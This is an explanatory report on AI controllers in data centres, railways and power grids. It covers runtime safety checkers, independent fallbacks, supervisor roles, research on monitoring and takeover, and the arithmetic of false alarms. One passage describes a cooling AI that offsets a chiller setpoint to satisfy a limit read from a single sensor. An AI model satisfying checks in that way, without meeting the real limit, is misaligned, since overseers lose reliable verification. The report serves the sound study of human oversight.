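Some checkers change an unsafe command as little as necessary to make it safe, rather than rejecting it outright. If an AI commands a pump to run at 100 per cent and anything above 80 is unsafe, the pump runs at 80. This avoids abrupt changeovers but needs more computation.

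The same pattern can protect against human error. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up. Its designers had set it to wait until after an alert pilot would have acted, because pilots dislike unnecessary interventions. One said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Operators could likewise turn off an industrial checker that rejects too many good actions.

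The checker and fallback also have to be independent of the AI. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network and its safety functions on the same chip, but in strictly separated parts, so that a crash or cyberattack on the AI's side would not disable the safety functions. Their experiments used only a pendulum and a small rover. Separate hardware or software is of limited use if both sides make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component can share its faults, and recommends backups that work by a different method. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy.

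### Why a bad timetable does not make trains collide

Railways separated safety from scheduling long before anyone proposed AI dispatchers. The interlocking prevents conflicting routes, whether a person or a program requests them. If an AI dispatcher sent two trains to the same stretch of track at once, the signal for the second would stay red. The error would cause a delay rather than a collision, provided the signalling worked and the train stopped.

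This makes it much less risky to let an AI schedule trains. Engineers can prove properties of an interlock because its task is narrow, and they don't have to repeat the proofs when someone replaces the scheduler. But the interlock doesn't take the timetable into account. It could not have prevented the deadlocks in Castagna and colleagues' train simulations, because trains can deadlock without ever being on a collision course.

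Trains can also fall back on stopping, which is usually safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe equivalents for other vehicles, such as an aircraft circling in a safe area. A data centre can return to its ordinary cooling rules, and a chemical plant to its conventional controls. But a power grid can't stop without causing a blackout. Its fallback has to keep the grid running, perhaps under the same conditions that made the AI's proposal unsafe, so it is much harder to design and verify than a red signal that stops a train.

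### What the checker cannot catch

A checker can enforce only the limits that someone has given it. For the Trane tests, engineers and facility managers drew up 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the results of those actions, such as water temperatures. The controller could guarantee that it met the action limits by never issuing a forbidden command, but it could only predict whether it would meet the limits on results. Luo and colleagues found that managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but could not list every possible problem in advance, which they had never needed to do.

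The list was also too restrictive in places. Some limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. Others ruled out things that the conventional controller did routinely. The team found these errors by comparing the two controllers' decisions and asking Trane which limits were necessary.

Checkers also depend on sensors, so an independent checker needs some measurements from sensors the AI doesn't use. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main water supply, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues consider this a clever correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. But if that sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was actually at 47 °F, and any check that relied on the same sensor would have missed the violation.

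Other actions are normally safe but harmful in certain situations. Opening a valve may be dangerous while a crew is repairing the pipe behind it, but a checker that reads only temperatures and pressures would allow it. Designers can add rules for situations they foresee. The F-16 system, for example, does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident.

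An action can also be safe now and cause trouble later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time checks mostly test for immediate dangers such as collisions, not for whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. On a grid, an AI might keep every command within its limits and still empty a battery at noon to relieve a line, leaving nothing for the evening peak. In the Czech incident, a check limited to V208 would have approved switching it off.

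In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) try to test language models' advice to industrial plants for some of these problems. Their central point is that a correct diagnosis can still lead to an unacceptable action. A model might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling, yet recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a doubtful flow measurement or comes too late. The test checks each proposal against the evidence, the model's authority, the plant's procedures and the simulated physical consequences, and rejects it if it fails any one of these checks. Taking no action, verifying a reading or asking a person can count as the right response.

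This makes the check broader but not complete. People still have to write the rules for each plant, and the first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column.

### How far AI control had spread by late 2026

The documented controllers have real authority, but over limited tasks.

| Where | What the AI controls | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Direct control at several sites by 2018 | About 30 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before |
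| Meta data centres | Airflow | Pilot from 2021, wider rollout under way in 2024 | 20 per cent less fan energy, 4 per cent less water |
| Two sites with Trane systems | Chiller plants | Three-month tests | 9 and 13 per cent less energy than conventional control |
| ENEOS Materials | Two valves on one column | Routine use for more than four years | 40 per cent less steam than manual control |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Commissioned in 2025 | 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam |
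| Swissgrid | Activation of control energy | Autopilot since 2025 | Faster, more precise and cheaper, without published figures |

AI control has probably gone furthest in data-centre cooling. Phaidra, co-founded by Jim Gao, who worked on Google's system, sells AI agents for this purpose. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* names data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, Aligned and AirTrunk as users, but the list doesn't show how much authority each has given the AI. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as in its early stages.

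Most of these systems control a single unit or facility. If the AI at ENEOS fails, the conventional controls can run the column, and the rest of the plant doesn't depend on the AI's decisions. A controller for a whole power grid would have to anticipate how each action affects equipment hundreds of kilometres away. Four years of good performance on one column is little evidence that an AI could do that.

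Swissgrid's autopilot falls in between. Its decisions help balance a national grid, but it performs one task and does not reroute power or relieve overloaded lines. Elsewhere in the industry, AI mostly has a supporting role. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and poor record-keeping limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

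The controllers at Google, Meta and ENEOS are specialised programs that output numbers, such as a valve position. Language-model agents, by contrast, can take instructions in ordinary words and use many kinds of software. They act directly on infrastructure only if their commands reach the equipment without a person confirming them, and most of the agent systems that companies and researchers described in 2026 do not work this way.

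Singh and Levstik (2026), in *Semantic Blindness*, describe Phaidra's products, in which a language-model assistant helps staff find and fix problems while separate, specialised agents monitor and optimise the equipment. Dong (2026), in *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift*, reports a case closer to direct control. A plant manager in China typed that there were urgent orders the next afternoon and that the batteries should charge while power was cheap. The energy management system produced a complete schedule within seconds, but a manager could still review it before it was carried out.

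A team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology has proposed gradually deploying language-model agents to assist power-grid dispatchers rather than replace them. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (Zhu Hanbin, 2026) describes the plan but does not report agents running a grid. The agents would start with individual tasks such as forecasting and fault analysis, then work across several control desks, and eventually coordinate dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. They could choose only from a set of safe actions, subject to the N-1 criterion, and human operators could take over.

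Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority for such agents: advice, proposals that need approval, and autonomy within set limits. An agent's authority may shrink during an emergency, for instance because a sensor has become unreliable, but the agent can't gain authority by arguing that it needs more. ADMITBench can test proposals at all three levels, but they say that passing it is not permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

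## What the human supervisor does

When an AI controller makes the individual decisions, people still choose its goals and limits, watch the results and deal with whatever it can't handle. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, called this work supervisory control and divided it into five functions: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn.

### Before, during and after operation

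| When | Function | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Plan | Decides what the AI should achieve and which tasks it may perform |
| Before | Instruct | Turns those decisions into priorities, thresholds and operating limits |
| During | Monitor | Watches both the infrastructure and the AI |
| During | Intervene | Overrides an action, changes a setting or switches to the fallback |
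| After | Learn | Reviews the results and decides what to change |

Planning involves value judgements, such as how much energy saving to give up for reliability. Google made such a judgement when it kept its cooling controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Instructing the controller can be difficult. The engineers and managers in the Trane tests wrote 83 limits, some of which contradicted each other.

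During operation, the supervisor needs to watch the AI controller as well as the infrastructure. A grid can appear to be working normally while its controller relies on a faulty sensor, and a supervisor who looks only at line loads won't discover the fault until a bad command takes effect. Interventions range from small to large. Switching the AI off is the simplest, but it returns every decision to people at once, probably at a bad time.

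Several people can share the five functions. A night-shift supervisor may only be able to monitor and intervene, under goals that managers set months earlier. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add a regulatory officer, who checks decisions against standards for trustworthy AI.

### One late train under automated rescheduling

AI4REALNET's clearest example of a supervised controller is a system that reschedules trains. According to *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), the system can change a train's speed, route or platform, and the order in which trains use a stretch of track. It detects a problem, chooses among these measures and carries out its choice. The supervisors adjust its priorities, its delay thresholds and the way it recalculates the timetable.

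An invented case shows how much those settings decide. Suppose the supervisor has told the system to ignore delays of less than three minutes, and to count each minute of delay to a fast train twice as heavily as a minute to a regional train. The system picks the order of trains with the lowest total of

weight × minutes of added delay.

A door fault makes a fast train five minutes late, so it will reach a junction at the same time as a regional train. The system multiplies each train's further delay by its weight, which is 2 for the fast train and 1 for the regional train. If the fast train goes first, the regional train waits six minutes, a weighted delay of 1 × 6 = 6. If the regional train goes first, the fast train gets stuck behind it and loses another four minutes, a weighted delay of 2 × 4 = 8. The system therefore sends the fast train first. With equal weights, it would send the regional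 train first, because the delays would be 6 and 4. The order changes when the fast train's weight falls below 1.5.

The regional train, however, carries passengers for a ferry, and the system has no data about ferries.

| Time | What happens | Does the supervisor have a real choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | The supervisor sets the weights and the threshold. | Yes, but without knowing which trains they will affect |
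| 8:00 | The system detects the five-minute delay. | No. The threshold determines that it will respond. |
| 8:01 | It compares the two orders and puts the fast train first. | No. The weights determine the result. |
| 8:02 | It carries out the change and reports it. | Yes, for four minutes, if the supervisor can reverse a single decision |
| 8:06 | The fast train is too close to the junction to stop without delaying both trains. | Hardly |
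| 8:16 | The regional train leaves the junction six minutes late. | Only about the consequences, for example by asking the ferry to wait |
| A week later | The supervisor reviews the week's delays. | Yes |

In describing the supervisor's role, neither the position paper nor the later article by Mussi and colleagues mentions a command that reverses a single decision. At 8:02, a supervisor who could change only the settings could save the ferry connection by lowering the fast train's weight below 1.5, but that would also change the order of trains at other junctions where fast and regional trains meet. The supervisor needs a narrower command, such as "this train first, at this junction, this morning".

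The recalculation settings also affect the supervisor's time. If the system searched for three minutes instead of one, it might find a better timetable, but it would report its decision at 8:04, leaving only two minutes to reverse it. With a lower delay threshold, the system would catch small delays before they spread, but passengers would have more changes to follow and the supervisor would have more to watch.

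At the weekly review, the right correction depends on what went wrong. If the system followed its priorities but those priorities didn't account for the ferry, the supervisor can raise the regional train's weight on that line or have engineers add the ferry timetable to the system's data. If the system predicted a six-minute wait and the train waited twelve, the system needs retraining, because new weights won't correct its predictions. The signalling prevents collisions in both cases.

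### What the supervisor needs

In the four minutes after 8:02, the supervisor has to notice the change, understand it and have information the system lacks. An explanation of how the system reached its decision helps, but it isn't enough. Mussi and colleagues distinguish explanations, which cover why a system acted, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now. A supervisor who may have to step in needs to see the current plan and the goals, trade-offs and limits behind it, and preferably have a way to adjust them. Mussi and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on how more transparency affects people's response times, workload or awareness of the situation.

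The supervisor also needs to know when the AI cannot handle a situation. In one of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, part of a controller's score depended on whether it raised an alarm when it could not solve a problem itself, according to Mussi, Losapio and colleagues. Such an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for a person to act and false alarms are rare enough that people keep responding. The project's power grid assistant is supposed to send its warnings with a confidence level and to limit their number so that operators can concentrate. GridOptions still lacks a measure of its own uncertainty, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider necessary for operators to trust it to the right degree.

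Supervisors need the authority to act on what they see. A supervisor who sees a bad decision but must telephone a manager before reversing it has less than four minutes to act. So does a supervisor with too many systems to watch. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, if each rail region runs for 30 minutes before it needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise seven regions (30 ÷ 5 + 1). If a storm cuts the 30 minutes to five, that person can supervise only two, and the other five have nobody watching them. (These figures are also invented.) A control room staffed for quiet days will therefore have too few supervisors when it most needs them.

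Finally, the supervisor needs knowledge that cannot be looked up on a screen in the moment. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list four kinds: how the network behaves, what the AI can and cannot do, how the supervisor's decisions affect colleagues, and where the supervisor's own judgement tends to be weak. Operators now learn most of what they know about the network's behaviour by making decisions themselves, so a supervisor who makes few decisions has to learn it another way.

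### From alarm screens to a list of tasks

Control rooms present information in a way that doesn't suit any of the supervisor's tasks very well. Marot and colleagues describe operators who face dozens of screens and have to rank the alarms, connect them and work out what to do. They call this the "supervise everything" approach and argue that it has reached its limit, because each new difficulty on the grid has brought another application with its own display.

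Their alternative is hypervision, in which software merges the alarms and data into a single ordered list of tasks. Each task shows the problem, its priority and the time left to solve it. It also shows the likely cause, recent related events, the people involved, and the available actions with their expected effects. The task stores the operator's decision so that people can review it and an AI can learn from it. Operators can pause a task to work on another and resume it later, pass it to a colleague, add their own tasks or change the order.

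Marot and colleagues give an example of why the time left to decide matters. At 7:00, forecasts show two possible failures. One, at about 9:00, would overload lines in the first area, and the operator has three corrective actions ready. The other, at about 8:30, would affect the second area, where only one preventive action would work and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide on it. An alarm screen would show both as overload warnings, while a task list sorted by decision deadline would put the second area well ahead of the first. The decision about the first area can wait, and waiting is worthwhile because the 8:00 forecast may show that the problem has gone away. The operator still has to judge whether the forecast for the second area is reliable enough to justify acting now, and whether the action would weaken the first area.

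Under full AI-based control, the AI would handle both problems, and the supervisor's list would contain only exceptions, such as a forecast the AI flags as unreliable or an action close to an operating limit. Ranking then matters more, because a supervisor who sees only exceptions may never learn of a problem the software ranked too low, whereas an operator who works through every problem would eventually reach it. Marot and colleagues want operators to be able to reorder the list, partly to correct such biases, but reordering doesn't help when the software never created a task for the problem.

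Mussi and colleagues describe an early open-source prototype whose four panels show a live view of the network, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In their illustration, an alert shows a line at 112 per cent of its limit, and the tool recommends rearranging a substation or reducing a generator's output by three megawatts. The project's progress report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes a hypervision tool that works for power grids, railways and air traffic. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, write that hypervision should let the operator and the AI refine a plan together, which they say current control-room tools don't allow.

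### Supervisor, director or assisted operator

A better display may not make up for a badly designed job, and researchers disagree about what the job should be. Mussi and colleagues object to making people passive supervisors, because their vigilance declines quickly, they tire and they lose skills they don't use. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* that people are not suited to supervising AI at all. They say designers expect a person to act as "a firewall for AI deficiencies", although the AI processes more data than the person can and uses a model the person doesn't understand. They argue that better AI makes this problem worse, because its remaining errors are harder to spot.

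This argument is partly convincing. A supervisor often doesn't need to follow the AI's reasoning to see that something is wrong. The operators at ENEOS could check the liquid level in the column, and a train supervisor can see a missed connection. The argument is stronger where the harm appears late or far away, as it can on a power grid. It also counts against requiring human approval before each action, since Zinsli and colleagues say that people are equally unsuited to judging an AI's recommendations and taking responsibility for them.

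Mussi and colleagues propose that the person act as a "director" who gives goals to one or more AI agents. The agents divide the work among themselves, either directly or under a coordinating agent. CORDIS reports that the project has developed agents that negotiate under such a director. In Sheridan's terms, the director spends less time monitoring and more time planning and instructing, which happen throughout the shift rather than weeks beforehand.

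In the ferry example, a director who knew about the connection could tell the agents at the start of the shift to protect it until nine o'clock. The agents would then send the regional train first, and nobody would have to catch the decision within four minutes. The director would use local knowledge, keep thinking about the traffic and probably understand the resulting plan better. But a director who forgot the ferry would be no better able to intervene at 8:02 than a passive supervisor, and might be busy instructing another agent. Goals can also conflict in ways that appear only when the agents act on them. On a quiet night, the director may have little to direct and become a passive supervisor again.

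Marot and colleagues reject full autonomy for large grids. They argue that running one requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which only people can reasonably provide today. They explicitly want the operator to do more than supervise automation. The assistant would warn, suggest and take on some tasks, while the operator stays in control and continues to develop expertise. In the ferry example, the assistant would show the dispatcher the delays each train order would cause, and the dispatcher would let the regional train go first.

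The dispatcher can use knowledge the system lacks, and practises the job every day. But each conflict needs a human decision, and in heavy disruption these decisions form a queue. Marot and colleagues warn that an assistant's persuasive recommendations could still lead operators to rely on the system and gradually lose their knowledge of the grid. They recommend regular training, manual problem-solving and reports on how the grid developed after each action, because operators now get little feedback on the effects of their decisions.

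They also suggest starting with routine, time-consuming tasks, where trust is easier to build. This may conflict with their wish to preserve skills, as an invented example from Zinsli and colleagues shows. A company that designs heating and ventilation systems lets an AI analyse each building's data and set the requirements, a task that seems suited to automation, while its staff still plan the system. The staff used to learn about buildings by doing this analysis. Without that knowledge, they can no longer plan as well as before or tell whether the AI's requirements are right. In the revised design, the staff analyse the data themselves and propose possible systems, and the AI gives evidence for and against each one.

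Zinsli and colleagues propose settling such questions before designing any screens. Their method rates each part of a job as low, medium or high on two criteria: how regularly people use the knowledge the task requires, and whether they can gain experience, reflect on it and test new ideas in practice. If a supervisor only adjusts train priorities, the job would probably rate low on the first criterion because the supervisor would rarely solve a traffic conflict. The weekly review could raise the rating on the second if the supervisor can change a setting and see the effect. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Waefler, 2025) offers similar ratings for whether a job working with an AI is motivating.

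Others see fewer human decisions as the main benefit. Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025), in *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, propose automating both the railway's points and the decisions about how to set them, to relieve dispatchers and signallers. They blame a shortage of skilled workers for human errors that make accidents more likely. If a railway can't recruit enough dispatchers, an assistant that still needs one dispatcher for each area does not solve the shortage, even if the job is a good one.

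The roles can also change with the time available. Koster and colleagues observed senior and regional operators in two sessions at TenneT's control room, where the operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was, and these two pull in opposite directions. A day ahead there is plenty of time, but the forecasts disagree. Close to real time, the problem is clear but urgent. Koster and colleagues designed a different way of working for each stage:

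- A day ahead, the operator picks two differing forecasts and has the AI test whether a plan made for one would also work under the other.
- Some hours ahead, the operator fixes the arrangement of one substation, has the AI optimise the rest, and repeats this until the plan is robust. The AI then checks the plan against each new forecast and warns the operator if it stops working well.
- After a sudden failure, the operator restricts the search to one region and to actions that take less than five minutes, and the AI quickly returns a few options.

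The operator directs the AI's search in all three but still decides which plan to adopt, so this is human-in-the-loop control in which the operator also does some of what the director does. It avoids the passivity that Mussi and colleagues object to, but gives the operator more work. Koster and colleagues expect so many optimisation results that the operator will need a separate panel to keep track of them.

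### How researchers measure the role

These arguments don't settle which role works best, and the user tests so far have been of AI that gives advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) measured trust, mental workload and usability with an early tool that recommended remedies to grid operators. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool*, studied GridOptions, which also leaves every action to the operator. Operators who find a tool easy to consult may not be able to supervise it when it acts alone. Marot, Zinsli, Koster and their colleagues have not yet tested their proposed designs with users.

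AI4REALNET has prepared a broader evaluation. CORDIS reports that it includes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and measures of how well the system recovers. The project has also written protocols for assessing people's workload, trust and user experience. CORDIS says the evaluation should also determine the "optimal balance between AI and human". AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. The progress report describes the protocols but gives no results from supervisors.

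Trust is an awkward measure of supervision because more trust is not always better. Mussi and colleagues want an operator's trust to match what the AI can do, since an operator who trusts the AI too much may neglect a necessary manual intervention. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions, ten of them bad. One supervisor reverses none of them and reports high trust. Another reverses eight of the bad decisions and five of the good ones, and reports doubts. The second supervisor has caught 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly overruled about 6 per cent of the good decisions, which a questionnaire about trust would not measure. To compare the roles properly, researchers would have to give supervisors, directors and assisted operators the same disruptions, include some AI errors, and count both the bad decisions they miss and the good ones they overrule.

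## How well supervisors notice failures and take over

Nobody has yet run such a comparison with AI controllers, but psychologists have studied people who watch machines since at least 1950. Most of their experiments involve pilots, air traffic controllers or plant operators working with conventional automation. Supervision depends on whether people notice that something is wrong and whether they can then run the system themselves, and the experiments are relevant to both.

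### Harder cases, less practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators used to prepare for these by handling easy cases all day. Once a machine handles those, operators are out of practice when a difficult case comes up.

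Bainbridge points out that an operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and will take over just when the plant is misbehaving. A novice overshoots and has to keep correcting, while an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Operators who only watch also lose their knowledge of the plant, because people retain what they use and learn mainly by seeing the results of their own decisions.

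Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have. Power grids could face the same problem. The first people to supervise an AI controller will probably be experienced operators, so good results in the first decade would be little evidence that their successors could take over.

Operators also keep a picture in their heads of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. According to Bainbridge, manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A supervisor who takes over at once has to act without it.

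Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. Someone must then notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the attention problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends the argument to AI. Endsley summarizes 30 years of research as showing that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. A learned controller adds to the difficulty because it has no readable rules. Supervisors have to work out from experience when to rely on it, and they often get this wrong. If the controller keeps learning, as the one in the Trane tests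 did, their experience goes out of date.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their understanding of a situation were only weakly related to their measured understanding. A supervisor who has lost track of the grid's state may therefore see no reason to look more closely.

One of Endsley's five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, was based on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now out of date. The problems of practice and attention remain even when the AI is capable, because a better controller fails less often, which gives its supervisors less practice at handling failures and more reason to trust it.

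### Watching traffic and controlling it

In the 1990s, the US planned to let airlines and pilots choose their routes more freely, which would have turned air traffic controllers partly into monitors. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) tested the effect in a simulator at the Federal Aviation Administration. The same controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios with moderate or heavy traffic, controlling the aircraft in some and only watching in others.

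Controllers answered timed questions about the traffic more slowly when they were only monitoring than when they were in control, and they remembered fewer aircraft positions. Heavy traffic slowed their answers sharply when they were monitoring but made no difference when they were in control. Yet they found monitoring less work and did not think their awareness had suffered, which fits Endsley's point about self-assessment.

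A second experiment, published by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman in 2001, measured how early air traffic controllers spotted aircraft on course to come too close. The figures here come from an online summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026). Fewer than 20 certified controllers handled an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. They spotted potential conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when in control and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. The whole difference came from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes.

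Two minutes could be decisive on a power grid. In the earlier example of an overheating line, an operator would have had only about a minute to decide what to do if the line had been at 90 per cent before the failure. But controllers did not miss significantly more conflicts when monitoring than when controlling the traffic themselves. In both jobs they missed about 65 per cent in heavy traffic and 15 per cent in moderate traffic, so putting them back in control would not have fixed the larger problem of missed conflicts. Both experiments had controllers watch aircraft that pilots were supposed to keep apart, which only approximates watching an AI.

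### When the automation breaks down

Other experiments have tested how people take over when a machine fails. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes decisions from coded rules. When the system failed, people with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much control they had kept before the failure also made a considerable difference. Endsley and Kiris favoured the explanation that people process information less actively when they watch than when they decide.

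Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the more general claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. They base this on a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 studies.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranking with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation with performance was 0.51 while the automation worked (16 studies) and −0.34 when people had to resume the task manually after a breakdown (nine studies). The harm seemed greatest when a machine went from interpreting information to choosing the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.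 That figure is uncertain because the individual results suggest it comes from only two experiments. Another limitation is that most of the 18 studies used students as participants.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim that more automation leads operators to perform worse after a failure. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with varying levels of automation. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and the predicted decline in performance after a failure did not appear.

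Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the computer system that guided the crews kept working. They also argued that the measure of awareness recorded whether crews knew which readings mattered, when it should have recorded whether they knew what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, a real effect could have gone undetected, and the crews' own ratings did point towards the predicted problems. Wickens and colleagues nonetheless conceded that it is still unknown whether the effect occurs in real control rooms.

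The first objection seems strong, but the nuclear study is still useful because grid supervisors will have to deal with failed equipment far more often than with a failed controller. A working AI may well help them do so, as the procedure system seems to have helped the nuclear crews. The laboratory results apply to the rarer case in which the AI itself has failed.

Recent evidence from grid control rooms is thin. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators said that more variable generation requires more active balancing and that automation is essential. But they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, partly because of earlier experience with outdated systems and too many tools. The survey asked about attitudes, so it can't show how well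 these operators would take over from an AI, and 15 people are too few to represent the profession.

### Why most alarms would be false

If people can't watch for rare faults, a second program could check the AI's actions and call a supervisor when something looks wrong. But if faults are rare enough, most of even a good checker's alarms will be false.

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is faulty, and that the checker catches 90 per cent of faulty actions but also flags 1 per cent of sound ones. (These figures are invented.) In a million actions, the results would be:

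| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

There are 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real. That is 0.9 per cent, or one in 112. In general,

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of actions that are faulty, *d* is the share of faults the checker catches and *f* is the share of sound actions it flags.

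Great Britain's control room took about 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026. At the same rates, that many actions would produce 18 real alarms, two missed faults and about 2,000 false alarms, or one every 22 minutes. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take about 67 hours a month, which a control room staffed around the clock could manage. Supervisors would find it harder to keep checking each alarm carefully, because there would be about 111 false alarms for every real one.

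Catching more faults would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if a checker caught every fault, only 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, because there are so many sound actions that a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Reducing that rate to 0.01 per cent would make nearly half the alarms real.

A second checker with the same accuracy that examined only the flagged actions would have a similar effect. It would pass on 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, but would wrongly clear nine of the 90 faults that the first checker had caught. The calculation assumes that the two checkers don't share a weakness, such as a faulty sensor.

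Without a checker, the supervisor would have to find the faults. An AI that acted every five minutes, as Google's cooling controller did, would make a faulty decision about once every 35 days at this rate. A supervisor working 40 hours a week would be on duty for one of these decisions about every five months.

### Fifteen minutes to take over

To take over after noticing a fault, the supervisor must diagnose it, choose a fallback, transfer control and stabilise the system, all of which takes time.

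An AI adjusts generators' output to follow demand, which is rising by 20 megawatts a minute. At 7:00 the meter that measures demand freezes, so the AI stops increasing output. Automatic reserves fill the growing gap, but they can supply only 300 megawatts and will reach that limit at 7:15. Generators take three minutes to start responding to an instruction and can then add 50 megawatts a minute, so the supervisor has until 7:12 to order more power.

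| Time | Step | What happens | Gap to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | | The meter freezes. | 0 MW |
| 7:04 | Notice | An alarm reports unusual use of reserves. | 80 MW |
| 7:08 | Diagnose | The supervisor compares several meters and finds the frozen one. | 160 MW |
| 7:09 | Choose a fallback | The conventional dispatch program uses the same meter, so the supervisor decides to instruct the generators manually. | 180 MW |
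| 7:10 | Transfer | The supervisor blocks the AI's commands and sends the first instructions. | 200 MW |
| 7:13 | Stabilise | The generators begin to respond. | 260 MW |
| 7:22 | | Generation has caught up with demand. | 0 MW |

The supervisor succeeds with two minutes to spare, about the delay that monitoring caused in the second air traffic experiment.

The fault is hard to notice here because the reserves keep the grid's frequency close to normal until they are nearly exhausted. Bainbridge describes this as a general weakness of automatic control, which can counteract a developing problem so well that nobody sees a trend until it is too late. Showing supervisors how much of the reserves is in use would help more than showing them the frequency. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compared its meters and raised an alarm when they disagreed would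 have saved most of the first eight minutes.

Diagnosis takes another four minutes because the alarm has several possible causes, such as a failed generator, a jump in demand, or a bad choice by the AI. The supervisor also has to find the cause under pressure. Sharma and Pursiainen note that in a crisis people's attention narrows and they tolerate less complexity.

Supervisors must also decide whether to step in at all. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with practising controllers, pilots and dispatchers, after teaching them the rules of a proposed air traffic system in which controllers would manage only the exceptions. Stepping in early may disrupt a system that was about to correct itself, but waiting for clear evidence may leave no time to act. At 7:04 the AI might just be responding slowly, and the supervisor can't be sure until 7:08.

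When a supervisor takes over, commands that the AI sent earlier may still be taking effect, and others may be waiting in a queue. If the supervisor raises a generator's output while an old command lowers it, the two will cancel out. The supervisor's colleagues also need to know who is in control.

Switching off the AI at 7:04 would not have helped, because it would have stopped new commands, which a grid needs to stay balanced. The generators would have stayed at their last settings while demand kept rising, and the reserves would still have run out at 7:15. An automatic handover to ordinary control rules, like the one in Google's cooling controller, would also have failed, because the conventional program relied on the same meter.

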